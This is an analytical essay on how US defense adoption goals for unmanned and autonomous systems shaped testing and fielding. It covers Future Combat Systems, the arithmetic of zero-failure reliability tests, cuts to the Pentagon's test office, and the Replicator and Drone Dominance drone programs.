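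Program engineers also rejected the demand for TRL 7, arguing that everything after TRL 6 was integration (fitting a proven technology into a vehicle) rather than technology development. GAO replied that fitting a device into the available space, weight and power is much of what TRL 7 demonstrates. The disagreement was partly about terminology, but it mattered in practice, as the vehicles' weight shows. Designers first planned for less than 20 tons, then found that this gave too little protection and raised the weight to between 27 and 29 tons. At that weight, it was no longer practical to fly the vehicles in a C-130, which had been a main reason for making them light.

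The Army had a stronger case for simulation. Its testers argued that computer models and stand-in equipment gave them early information and would help them fix faults faster. GAO agreed that this was useful but insisted on physical tests of the whole system. I think GAO was right, because nobody had built such a network before and a model can only include the kinds of failure its designers have thought of.

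The Defense Department replied to GAO on March 3, 2009, a month before Gates's announcement. It agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations to the Secretary but objected to the advice that Congress restrict the 2010 budget until the review was complete. It also argued that GAO wanted too much testing before low-rate production, the small first batch. Operational testing normally uses vehicles from that batch, so the department cannot finish the testing until they are built.

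That objection has some force, but GAO's request was less circular. It wanted contractors to build prototypes that matched the production model and test them in realistic conditions before production began, which the department's policy already required. The department agreed with the recommendation but still planned to test stand-ins, which did not resolve the problem.

### What set the pace

The main evidence for blaming Congress's one-third goal is the instructions that section 220 gave the Army. These instructions probably had some effect on how many robots the Army included. The best place to look for a direct link between the goal and that number would be the plans that the Secretary of Defense was due to send Congress in January 2001.

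The timing suggests that the Army's own schedule, rather than Congress's target, led it to commit to unproven technology. Congress wanted a third of the vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The Army planned to have its first unit operational by December 2010, and that date forced it to develop, test and build at the same time. With only Congress's deadline to meet, the Army could have spent several more years on technology before starting. The 2004 restructuring moved the first unit to 2015, the same year as Congress's deadline, but the Army explained the change as a way to reduce risk.

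GAO attributed the concurrency directly to the Army's 2010 date, and its 2004 testimony does not mention Congress's goal. The Army also told GAO that it had hired Boeing to manage the program because its usual process could not meet the aggressive timeline of General Eric Shinseki, then the Army chief of staff. Shinseki had announced his plan to transform the Army in October 1999, a year before Congress set its goal. The omission of that goal from the testimony is only moderate evidence that it did not cause the concurrency, because GAO was auditing the program's management and did not need to trace every political influence. The explicit references to Shinseki's timetable are better evidence.

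The Army's choices when money ran short do not suggest that the goal was a priority either. It initially left two of the four classes of drone unfunded, restored them in 2004, and dropped them again in 2007, while it kept all eight types of crewed vehicle. This evidence is indirect, because drones did not count toward the goal for ground vehicles.

Most of the troublesome technologies also had little to do with unmanned driving. The light armor and the active protection system were for crewed vehicles, and the network was for the whole force. Even if Congress had never set a goal for unmanned vehicles, the Army would still have needed all three by its chosen date.

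*Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a RAND study led by Christopher Pernin, likewise puts much of the blame on the Army's requirements. The Army committed to a demanding concept before analysts had shown it was feasible, then relied on immature technologies to achieve it. These causes point much more to the 2010 date and the wish to transform the Army than to a goal for unmanned vehicles.

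Budget politics seems a plausible reason for the hurry, though its influence is harder to isolate and the officials who spoke to GAO stressed culture. Leaders who want irreversible momentum presumably expect someone to try to reverse it, and the Pentagon had cancelled the Army's Crusader howitzer in 2002. Getting a program into development quickly gives it a large budget that a later chief or defense secretary would have to take away.

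One congressional target had a traceable effect on the program. Starting in fiscal year 2003, Congress required the Army to field a new crewed cannon early, and it later required by law eight prototypes by the end of 2008 and early production vehicles by fiscal year 2010. GAO listed meeting this requirement among the objectives of the Army's 2004 restructuring of the program, but did not list the one-third goal.

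The Army decided it needed 18 early cannons, enough for a battalion, and began buying parts for them in 2008. Only two of the eight prototypes arrived in fiscal year 2008. The armor, radios and active protection system were years from maturity, so none of the 18 would meet the program's minimum requirements or be fit for deployment. The Army intended to use them for training. GAO also worried that cannon production would become an argument against delaying the other vehicles, because a pause would leave the factory's workers idle.

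Congress set a specific, near-term requirement for the cannon and repeated it in successive spending laws, while the one-third goal was distant and carried no penalty. The evidence that the cannon requirement caused premature commitment is much stronger than the evidence that the one-third goal did. Although this is only one program, the comparison suggests that a target is most likely to cause premature commitment when it names a product and a near date, and that whether the system is unmanned matters little.

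### How both goals ended

Neither goal produced the force that Warner wanted. The Air Force and the Navy had merged their unmanned combat aircraft into a joint program, but the Pentagon ended it in 2006. In 2010 the Air Force had none of the 30 or more unmanned deep strike aircraft that Congress had specified.

Because Future Combat Systems was cancelled, the Army had none of its combat vehicles, crewed or unmanned, in service in 2015. It could be argued, on a strained reading, that the Army met the goal, since a third of zero is zero. The failure had no legal consequence, and it is unclear that anyone in the Army would have acted differently in 2009 if the goal had been about to expire.

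### Commitment without much fielding

The Army committed to Future Combat Systems prematurely, tying a schedule, a lead contractor and most of its future vehicle budget to technologies that it had not shown to work. According to the spending plan in GAO's 2006 report, development alone would cost about $18.9 billion by the end of fiscal year 2009. Some of that work was useful to later programs, but the Army did not get the vehicles.

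The Army came closer to premature fielding with the equipment it planned to give existing units. It intended to start equipping infantry brigades in fiscal year 2011 with a small robot, a small drone, sensors, radios and a missile launcher, and to reach 43 brigades by 2025. In 2008 it ran three tests of this equipment. One test included the robot, in a version that did not represent the production model, and testers used a stand-in for the drone.

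The Army then allowed 12 weeks in 2009 for three more tests, including the time to learn from each before the next. It would have 8 to 12 weeks to study the last results before a production decision in December, though it had needed eight months to report on a single test in 2008. The final versions of two redesigned sensors would not arrive until February 2010, two months after the decision on whether to build them. GAO recommended testing production-representative equipment before approving production.

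The Army kept this part of the program after the main cancellation and approved a small first batch, but dropped most of the equipment in 2011 after disappointing tests, so premature fielding was limited. Early versions of the smallest drone were a partial exception, since the Pentagon's 2008 criteria called for 36 of them to be operational with a brigade of the 25th Infantry Division.

The design called for premature reliance on autonomous systems, though that reliance never happened in practice. Unlike soldiers in a heavy tank, who still have armor if the radio fails, soldiers in the new vehicles would have depended on the network to avoid being hit, and on robots and drones to find threats first. Better training could not have removed that dependence, because the Army had given up the armor to save weight. When the designers let the vehicles grow to nearly 30 tons, they in effect restored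 some of the protection that worked without the network.

The Army still had its old tanks and expected to keep much of its heavy force until at least 2020, so the cancellation did not leave soldiers without vehicles. The danger would have been greater if the Army had replaced those tanks on schedule and then discovered in combat that the network could not handle a full brigade.

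## How a fixed deadline cuts into reliability testing

Testers can find a fault such as an overloaded network before a war only if they have time to run enough trials. The more reliable the system has to be, the more trials they need, and a demanding requirement takes a surprisingly large number.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the Army wants a self-driving supply truck that completes at least 99 missions out of 100. Testers send a truck on n missions, and it completes all of them. A truck that falls short of the requirement might have done the same by luck. If a truck has probability R of completing each mission, and the missions are independent, its chance of completing all n is R^n. The testers have to make n large enough that a truck below the requirement would rarely pass.

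Testers often take "rarely" to mean one time in twenty, which they call 95 percent confidence. For a confidence of C, they need R^n to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The inequality changes direction because ln(R) is negative. For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, the right-hand side is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the truck has to complete 299 missions without a failure. A reliability requirement of 90 percent takes 29 missions, and 99.9 percent takes 2,995.

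The derivation above shows that a truck less than 99 percent reliable would pass the test less than one time in twenty. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) defines "confidence" slightly more strongly, as the probability that the actual reliability is at least the stated figure. If nearly all of a contractor's trucks are below 99 percent, most of those that pass will still be below it and will have passed by chance.

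The figure of 299 is also a minimum, because it applies only if no mission fails. With one failure, the testers need 473 missions to support the same claim. Engineers who test heart valve parts for fatigue use the same rule, and *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) gives 46 parts as the sample size for 90 percent reliability when one may break. A test that allows no failures needs the fewest missions but is hard to pass. A truck that is exactly 99 percent reliable has only a 5 percent chance of passing. To have an 80 percent chance, it must fail no more than about one mission in 1,300.

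Some requirements instead set an average time between failures, such as 100 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate and the average interval is M, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−T/M). Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, gives T = M × ln(1/(1 − C)). At 95 percent confidence the logarithm is about 3, so the truck has to run for about 300 hours without failing, three times the required interval. For an interval of 1,000 hours, one truck would have to run day and night for about four months. Testers can split the hours among several trucks, but they will then see fewer of the faults that come with age.

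### A program that slips by four months

A program might have 24 months to deliver an autonomous truck, with the first 18 planned for development and the last six for testing. At 50 missions a month, testers could run 300 missions, just enough to show 99 percent reliability if none of them fails.

Development then takes 22 months instead of 18, but the end date doesn't change. The testers have two months left, enough time for 100 missions. Even if the truck completes every one, they can claim with 95 percent confidence only that its reliability is at least 0.05^(1/100), or about 97 percent.

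| Slip in development | Missions left | Reliability supported if none fails | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 months | 200 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 months | 100 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 months | 50 | 94.2% | 5.8% |

Developers overran by 22 percent, so testers lost two thirds of their missions, and the highest failure rate they cannot rule out tripled. The truck may be no less reliable as a result, but a unit planning 1,000 supply runs would now have to allow for 30 failures instead of the 10 it had hoped to plan for.

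The shorter test is also easier to pass. A truck that is only 98 percent reliable on each mission has about a 0.2 percent chance of completing 300 missions without a failure and a 13 percent chance of completing 100. Managers who want a good result are therefore more likely to get one by shortening the test, even if everyone runs it honestly.

A fixed deadline also leaves less time for repairs. If the truck fails on mission 60, engineers may need a month to find the cause, leaving less than a month in the schedule. Without a repair, testers can claim a reliability of only about 95 percent after one failure in 100 missions.

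A manager in this position has alternatives to a shorter test. With three times as many trucks, drivers and safety crews, the testers could still run 300 missions in two months. That costs money, and it only works if the contractor has built enough trucks by then. The manager can also keep the full six months of testing and let the factory start on the original date, an overlap known as concurrency. If the factory starts in month 25 and makes 20 trucks a month, and testers find a steering fault at the end of month 27, the Army will own 60 trucks that need rebuilding.

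With concurrency, the Army at least still gets the test evidence. If it keeps the 60 trucks in a depot until the tests are over, it has committed money too early but has not put its soldiers at risk. But keeping the trucks there is awkward, because soldiers are waiting for them and an official who reports the steering fault is also reporting that somebody wasted a lot of money.

### Why autonomy takes more evidence

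The zero-failure rule assumes that testers use the same machine throughout and run it in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for a self-driving truck than for one with a driver.

Developers change software often. If they update the truck's driving software every month, no version completes more than 50 missions, which support a reliability claim of only 94 percent. The type of change determines how much of the earlier evidence still applies. A correction to the fuel gauge probably leaves most of it intact, but if the developers retrain the part that recognizes obstacles, the truck may hit a fence that it used to avoid. A deadline makes this worse because developers tend to make the most fixes in the last few weeks, so the version that reaches the troops has the shortest test record.

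The test conditions matter as much as the number of missions. Suppose a tenth of real missions will be in snow, but the testers run all 300 of theirs in summer. If the truck is 99 percent reliable in other conditions but fails every time it snows, its real reliability is about 89 percent, even though the testers' calculations were correct. A human driver new to this truck has at least driven other vehicles in snow. To show 99 percent reliability separately in each of five conditions, such as snow, dust, darkness, forest and city streets, testers would need 1,495 missions. At 50 a month, that would take about 30 months, which is longer than the whole program.

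Trucks that run the same software also share its faults. If 100 ordinary trucks each have a 1 percent chance of breaking down on a given day, the unit loses about one a day, and a few spares are enough. Suppose instead that the driving software fails in low sun, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The average failure rate is the same, but all 100 trucks stop on the same morning, and identical spares don't help because they run the same software. Shared faults also limit what a test can show. If ten trucks each cover the same course thirty times in the same weather, they complete 300 missions but provide much less evidence than 300 independent missions would.

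Developers may also know what the test contains. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies the method to software that sorts cases into two groups, allows for the possibility that developers have already calibrated a system to pass. This need not be dishonest, since a contractor who knows the test course will naturally practise on it, but the result then shows only how well the system performs on that course.

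Software does not wear out, and a correction can reach the whole fleet in a day. Developers can also replay thousands of recorded missions through each new version, which is probably the best answer to the problem of updates, but replay does little for conditions that nobody has recorded. On balance, an autonomous truck still needs a longer test than a crewed one, so the same four-month slip does more damage.

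### What happens to delivery dates

The end date holds in the example, but it usually slips in the Pentagon's most expensive programs. Of the 75 major programs in its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that 43 had delivered a first usable capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 had not yet delivered and expected to take an average of 149 months, or over 12 years. Six of the remaining programs were still working out a new date, so the average will probably rise.

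These delays cost a great deal, but they also give testers time. A program that falls four months behind can still fly all its test missions if it delivers four months late. The risk to reliability comes from programs that postpone their tests without postponing delivery.

GAO looked closely at 32 major programs, mostly in development or early production. Two had officially delayed their delivery dates by roughly a year or more since the previous assessment. Eight others had delayed steps that come before delivery, such as operational testing or the decision on full production, without changing the delivery date. GAO expects most of those delivery dates to slip eventually, and the earlier delays it has recorded make that likely. Until the dates change, though, managers have a plan with too little testing and a reason to make that plan work.

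The dates are for individual ship, missile and aircraft programs, which face ordinary schedule pressure. GAO attributes the delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes, and does not mention any target for unmanned or autonomous systems.

### The rapid pathway

The middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route, has a firmer deadline of five years. It is meant for technology that is close to ready, but 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technology, some at only technology readiness level (TRL) 3 or 4.

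The five years did not solve this problem. GAO found that seven of the eight current programs whose progress it examined still had immature technologies. Eleven programs since 2018 had started without identifying their critical technologies, so nobody could say how mature those technologies were. One was the XM30, an infantry vehicle formerly called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. The Army took seven years to list the vehicle's critical technologies and then found that several were immature.

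The XM30 also shows that the deadline is less strict than it looks. The Army put the program on the pathway in 2018, but officials count the five years from 2021, when it first committed funds. Other programs leave the pathway and continue outside it. The Air Force's new engines for the B-52 bomber will enter use 14 years after they started on the pathway.

By contrast, the F-15EX fighter program started with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. GAO treats it as evidence that mature technology speeds delivery. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of this approach, since the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s and would have been an easier program under any rules. Still, there is no evidence in the record that starting with immature technology saves time.

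GAO blames the Pentagon's policy for this. Under the policy, the pathway is not for programs that are mainly developing technology, but programs may use it to mature their capabilities, and there is no minimum maturity level. A program manager could reasonably read the policy either way. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to require mature technology at the start or to develop the immature parts separately. The best-supported cause is therefore the lack of a minimum maturity requirement. The five-year limit may have encouraged optimism, but it isn't specific to autonomous systems, and it doesn't set a target for how many systems the services adopt.

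The rapid pathway does change who checks the results. The law does not class a program on this pathway as a major program, even if it costs as much as one. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must oversee major programs. It can add a rapid program to its list, but the statute does not require it to. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more rapid programs. As of February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times.

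Some of the other 95 or so may be small or well tested by their own service, so they are not necessarily untested weapons. The test office's staff, whose work depends on operational testing, told GAO they feared that the services could use the fast route to avoid it. GAO reported this as a concern and did not name a program that had done so.

### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the test office. It had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth reduced it to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week. By January 2026 it was back up to 45.

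GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee testing. Each remaining staff member had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. For about two months, staff had no proper access to test data because a contractor ran the database. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

The cuts were uneven. GAO counted 19 land warfare posts before the order, 4 just after it and 5 in January 2026, while the cyber group went from 10 to 5 and back up to 9. The office also lost a directorate covering emerging technologies. An army robot would presumably have fallen under land warfare, emerging technologies or both.

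The office's list of programs also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programs for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with 2.1 before. This rough measure ignores military staff and contractors, but including contractors would make the change look larger.

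Hegseth justified the order in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Cutting them, he argued, would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he described the broader philosophy, as Military Times reported: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

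This argument has some merit. Troops who wait 12 years for a better weapon use a worse one in the meantime, and a tester who demands another 200 missions does not bear the consequences. The services also have their own test organizations, so there is duplication. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and no ally of Hegseth's, called the office valuable but burdensome. He thought that its scope had grown and that "scaling it back might make some sense", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

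GAO thinks the Pentagon tests inefficiently. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the policies for the two pathways with most of the spending largely failed to call for involving testers early or testing in repeated cycles. Better methods might well give the same evidence in less time, but they need testers from the start of a program, which is hard to arrange with a third of the staff.

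The claim that the office is redundant is weaker than it first appears, because the services run most of the tests and the office, like an auditor, checks that they designed the tests properly and reported the results honestly. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force's own testers might lack the clout to get a problem fixed. LaPlante and most of the other critics in that article are former officials who worked with the office or in it, so they may overrate the office's value. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on their authority, because a service that wants its truck by month 24 is badly placed to judge whether 100 missions were enough.

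Cutting "non-statutory" work could also reduce oversight of the rapid programs, since the statute does not name them and an official could call overseeing them non-statutory. Yet these are the programs that most often start with immature technology, and Congress had just funded closer scrutiny of them.

There is also little evidence that the testing office slowed delivery. GAO does list poor test results among the causes of delay, but in most such cases the weapon was already faulty, and without the test the troops would have found the fault later. Immature technology and unfinished software take years to fix, whoever reviews the test plan. Expected delivery times were longer in the first assessment after the cuts than the year before, but that is weak evidence against Hegseth, because programs this large take much longer than a year to respond to any change.

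Congress asked the Pentagon for a report on the effects of the reorganization, and by May 2026 the department had missed the deadline. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August, members of both armed services committees complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. They also noted that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31.

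The annual saving of $300 million is small compared with the money at stake. It is about 0.0125 percent of the more than $2.4 trillion the Pentagon plans to spend on its most expensive weapons. The Air Force spent more than $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in 2025. That equals 23 years of the saving. However, the test office had its full staff for nearly all of the program's 13 years, and that did not prevent the loss.

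Military Times notes that nobody has yet confirmed a case of troops receiving a faulty weapon because of the cuts. This is only partly reassuring, because few weapons can have gone from reduced testing to the field in a year, and the office that lost its staff is also the one most likely to notice a fault. Hegseth may be right that some acquisition risk is worth taking, but operational risk rises when nobody has measured how often a system fails. A commander who knows that a truck fails on 3 missions in 100 can keep spare drivers and old trucks ready. Without that figure, the commander takes the same risk without preparing for it.

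### The responsible AI office

AI software has a separate set of checks. A division of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI." In 2022 the department set out 64 tasks, including building the tools and procedures for assessing AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined the department's progress.

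*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during its reorganization. A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter.

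The 29 unfinished tasks are hard to interpret, because a training course and a test method each count as one. GAO's survey, which asked ten military organizations about one AI project each, gives a better idea of what the gaps mean in practice. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. GAO warns against generalizing from these ten projects, a small sample of at least 378. The answers date from the summer of 2025, when the council had not yet resumed.

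Monitoring matters more for AI than for most equipment because an AI system can fail in conditions that testers could not try. Someone therefore has to watch for failures once the system is in use. A unit that doesn't can rely on the system prematurely even when the original test was sound.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office under the research and engineering chief. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that this was an opportunity "to move much more quickly". The reorganization may speed up the delivery of AI tools, but the vacancies suggest that the safety work has not sped up in the same way. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs.

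The council stopped meeting more than a year before the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 appeared, so the strategy's call for faster adoption does not explain the lapse. Officials said that they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Work on new AI tools therefore took some time away from oversight, but so did other work on safety, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to meet a numerical target.

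### Targets and general hurry

None of GAO's three 2026 reports attributes a weakened test or an empty post to an adoption target. The link to speed is clearest for the test office, because Hegseth gave speed as a reason. According to DefenseScoop, he said in a video that the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster". He wanted faster delivery of every kind of weapon, and he also wanted to save money.

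The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, according to the news story *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The test office lost about three quarters of its authorized posts. The department-wide cuts cannot explain most of that loss, so someone must have chosen to cut the office much more deeply than the rest.

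Two former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a more specific motive for the cuts: the Pentagon wanted to field new programs such as Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, very quickly. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the test office, summed up the logic as "No testers, no failures." No one else in these accounts comes closer to naming a deadline behind the cuts, but this is a guess about motive, with no document to support it. Even if the guess is right, a deadline for fielding one missile defense system is different from a target for adopting autonomy.

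The cuts to the test office could still make a later target more dangerous. If a service with a delivery quota reduced a 300-mission test to 100 missions, someone outside the service would have to notice and object, and be senior enough for a general to listen. The office's staff now cover nearly twice as many programs each, and no one there is assigned to review most programs on the rapid pathway. The office has also lost its senior deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's.

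## What recent drone delivery goals counted and delivered

In August 2023, almost two years before the Pentagon cut the test office, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems across air, land and sea within 18 to 24 months. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander could accept losing them. Hicks wanted large numbers to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops.

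There was no penalty for missing the goal, but Hicks had announced it publicly and received weekly written updates on it, which made it hard for the services to ignore.

### How Replicator chose its systems

Hicks announced the number before anyone had chosen the systems. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, compare this to the moonshot. They kept the plan quiet because they expected opponents inside the Pentagon to weaken it.

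A small team had first checked whether the Pentagon could build enough systems that were ready, or at least "ready-enough". The team looked for prototypes and programs that already had funding, and concluded that two years was ambitious but realistic. Hicks and Sherman give no reliability figure in their account of this check.

The services then nominated systems, and regional commanders said what they needed. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Choosing systems this way normally takes one to two years, but Replicator's officials had about three months. Hicks approved a first group shortly before Christmas 2023, although some service leaders had wanted more market research.

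Officials saved time by doing the paperwork in parallel. For example, they confirmed a military requirement together on a secure call instead of sending a memo from one office to the next. Hicks insisted that this was not concurrency, because nobody was building "fighter jets before the design is done". The distinction is sound for the paperwork, since speeding up a memo doesn't remove any evidence about whether a drone works.

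The short deadline favored products already in production. Aditi Kumar, DIU's principal deputy director until early 2025, said at the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that officials bought some systems because they were ready to scale up and took a chance on others that were new. The Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator picks a target and then dives into it, was ready to scale up. Forces in Ukraine were already using it, though Kumar recalled that its maker was still producing it in single digits.

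This is nearly the reverse of what happened in Future Combat Systems. In 2003, the Army's 2010 date was far enough away for planners to count on technologies that did not exist yet. An official who must deliver thousands of machines in two years has good reason to choose ones that already work. Kumar acknowledged that the bets on new systems were risky because they used up resources and might add nothing to the count by the deadline. The Pentagon made them anyway to bring new companies into the defense industry. So when Replicator chose immature hardware, the deadline was probably not the cause.

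Hicks and Sherman's favorite precedent supports the same view. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed thousands of mine-resistant trucks to Iraq, overlapping production, testing and fielding. GAO judged the approach successful but noted that the program relied only on proven technologies.

### The software that the count left out

Because the goal was a number of machines, officials got no credit for software, and at first they neglected it. After Hicks's speech, Kumar recalled, "we all went to hardware". She came to think that thousands of drones were not much help to a commander who had no good way to direct them. Commanders need software that lets machines from different makers share sensor data, divide up targets and keep operating when the radio fails.

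The work started slowly because the data was scattered. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator, said his team spent about six months collecting test results and operational records where developers could use them. The second group of purchases, which Hicks approved in mid-2024, focused more on software, and the Pentagon chose seven companies to supply it.

Replicator could have delivered every drone on time without working out how to coordinate large numbers of them, and that work was still unfinished at the deadline. In August 2025 Kumar said that coordinating more than about 30 systems was much harder than coordinating fewer, and that the department had yet to work through the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) concluded that swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another without a person directing them,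 would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

### Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract

The Congressional Research Service, citing one former defense official, reported that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. That official appears to be Allen, since the report links to the Brookings event where he spoke. At the event, Allen called the result "a win and sort of mission accomplished" because thousands more drones were on contract and still coming off the assembly line.

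The best-known evidence that Replicator failed therefore seems to come from Allen, who declared it a success. He counted contracts as well as deliveries, while the goal was to field the systems. He had also left in June, so his figure doesn't cover the last two months before the deadline.

The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked on Replicator, and also concluded that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones. "Multiple thousands" must mean at least 2,000, so unless deliveries rose sharply at the end, the initiative missed its public goal by more than half. The exact target is classified, and even some executives whose companies held contracts didn't know it. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether industry met the goal on time and that it may have done so since.

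The newspaper's sources disagreed about the cause. Some blamed DIU for favoring new companies, a few of which had only prototypes, while others blamed the Pentagon's buying process or wildfires near factories in California. One former official said the Trump administration had given Replicator low priority because it was a Biden program. The complaint about prototypes fits best with Kumar's own account of the bets, but the other explanations could also be partly true.

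The reported technical problems are more worrying than the shortfall. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that some systems were unreliable and others were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials chose them. The Switchblade 600 struggled against electronic warfare, according to the radio station WJBC's summary of the same investigation. Troops also had trouble working out how to use some systems in the field, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's coverage of it. These findings rest mostly on unnamed sources, and none includes a failure rate.

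The drone boats had the most visible failures. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. BlackSea, which built one of the two boats, was already making dozens a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company, according to The Independent. This looks like concurrency, despite what Hicks said about fighter jets. Kumar responded to such incidents by saying that blowing up some boats is what testing looks like, which is a good answer for prototypes but a weaker one once production is under way.

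Allen's best evidence came from an Army brigade commander who visited in May 2025. A year earlier, the brigade had owned no modern drones. Replicator supplied it with Switchblades and two kinds of reconnaissance drone, and the commander found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour going through a "laundry list" of things to fix. The drones were useful but unfinished, and a count of deliveries would include them whether or not anyone fixed the problems on the list.

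The Pentagon later moved Replicator from DIU to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under U.S. Special Operations Command. It told The Washington Times (2025) that the change would ensure rapid buying and fielding. By then, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, DIU's director of commercial engagement had called Replicator a "prototype effort". A prototype effort is a much more modest aim than fielding thousands of systems to deter China.

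### Drone Dominance and its first deliveries

The Pentagon's next goal was far larger. In December 2025 it launched Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion program for small one-way attack drones, which explode when they hit their target. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from a nose camera.

Officials have described the goal in different terms. West and Metz, who ran the program, told the Senate in written testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), that they planned to "purchase" over 200,000 drones by January 2028. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, promised in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* to "field" more than 200,000 by 2027. The Pentagon could meet a purchasing goal by signing contracts in the last month, but a fielding goal requires working factories and military units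 that are ready to take the drones.

The program has four main phases, each beginning with a competition called a Gauntlet. Troops fly the entries through mission scenarios, and the makers with the highest scores receive orders. Gauntlet 1 took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The Pentagon wanted 30,000 drones from the winners, 15,000 within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

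More than five months later, the program's public tracker showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Only three of the 11 winning companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries and other parts, because the law bars the military from using cheap Chinese ones.

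The military had not yet accepted some of the delivered drones. The tracker listed all the deliveries from three companies as "pending inspection", including 2,000 from Ukrainian Defense Drones, which had delivered its full order. Inspectors might have found bad components, or the paperwork might just have been slow.

| What officials count | Replicator, about June 2025 | Gauntlet 1 drones, August 2026 |
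|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Multiple thousands" | 30,000 |
| Ordered or on contract | Thousands | 22,320 |
| Delivered | Hundreds | 13,440 |
| Accepted after inspection | No public figure | At most 11,440 |
| Usable in a mission | No public figure | No public figure |

The Pentagon had achieved between 74 percent and 38 percent or less of its Gauntlet 1 goal, depending on the row. The last row matters most to a soldier, but it is the hardest to fill in because trained operators have to fly the drones in realistic conditions with charged batteries.

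The late deliveries are mildly reassuring about premature fielding, because the Pentagon let the delivery date slip and kept inspecting the drones. But the pressure will grow if the January 2028 goal refers to deliveries. The factories would then have to deliver about 11,700 drones a month for 16 months from late August 2026, more than four times their average rate since Gauntlet 1.

### What the trials decide

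The trials do affect which companies get orders. Only 11 of about 25 companies won orders in Gauntlet 1. In June 2026, 49 companies entered a qualifying event for Gauntlet 2, and 19 went through (sUAS News, 2026, *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage*). Gauntlet 2 took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, that summer. The Pentagon then ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, which came first in close-quarters fighting, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which came first in long-range strikes (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*).

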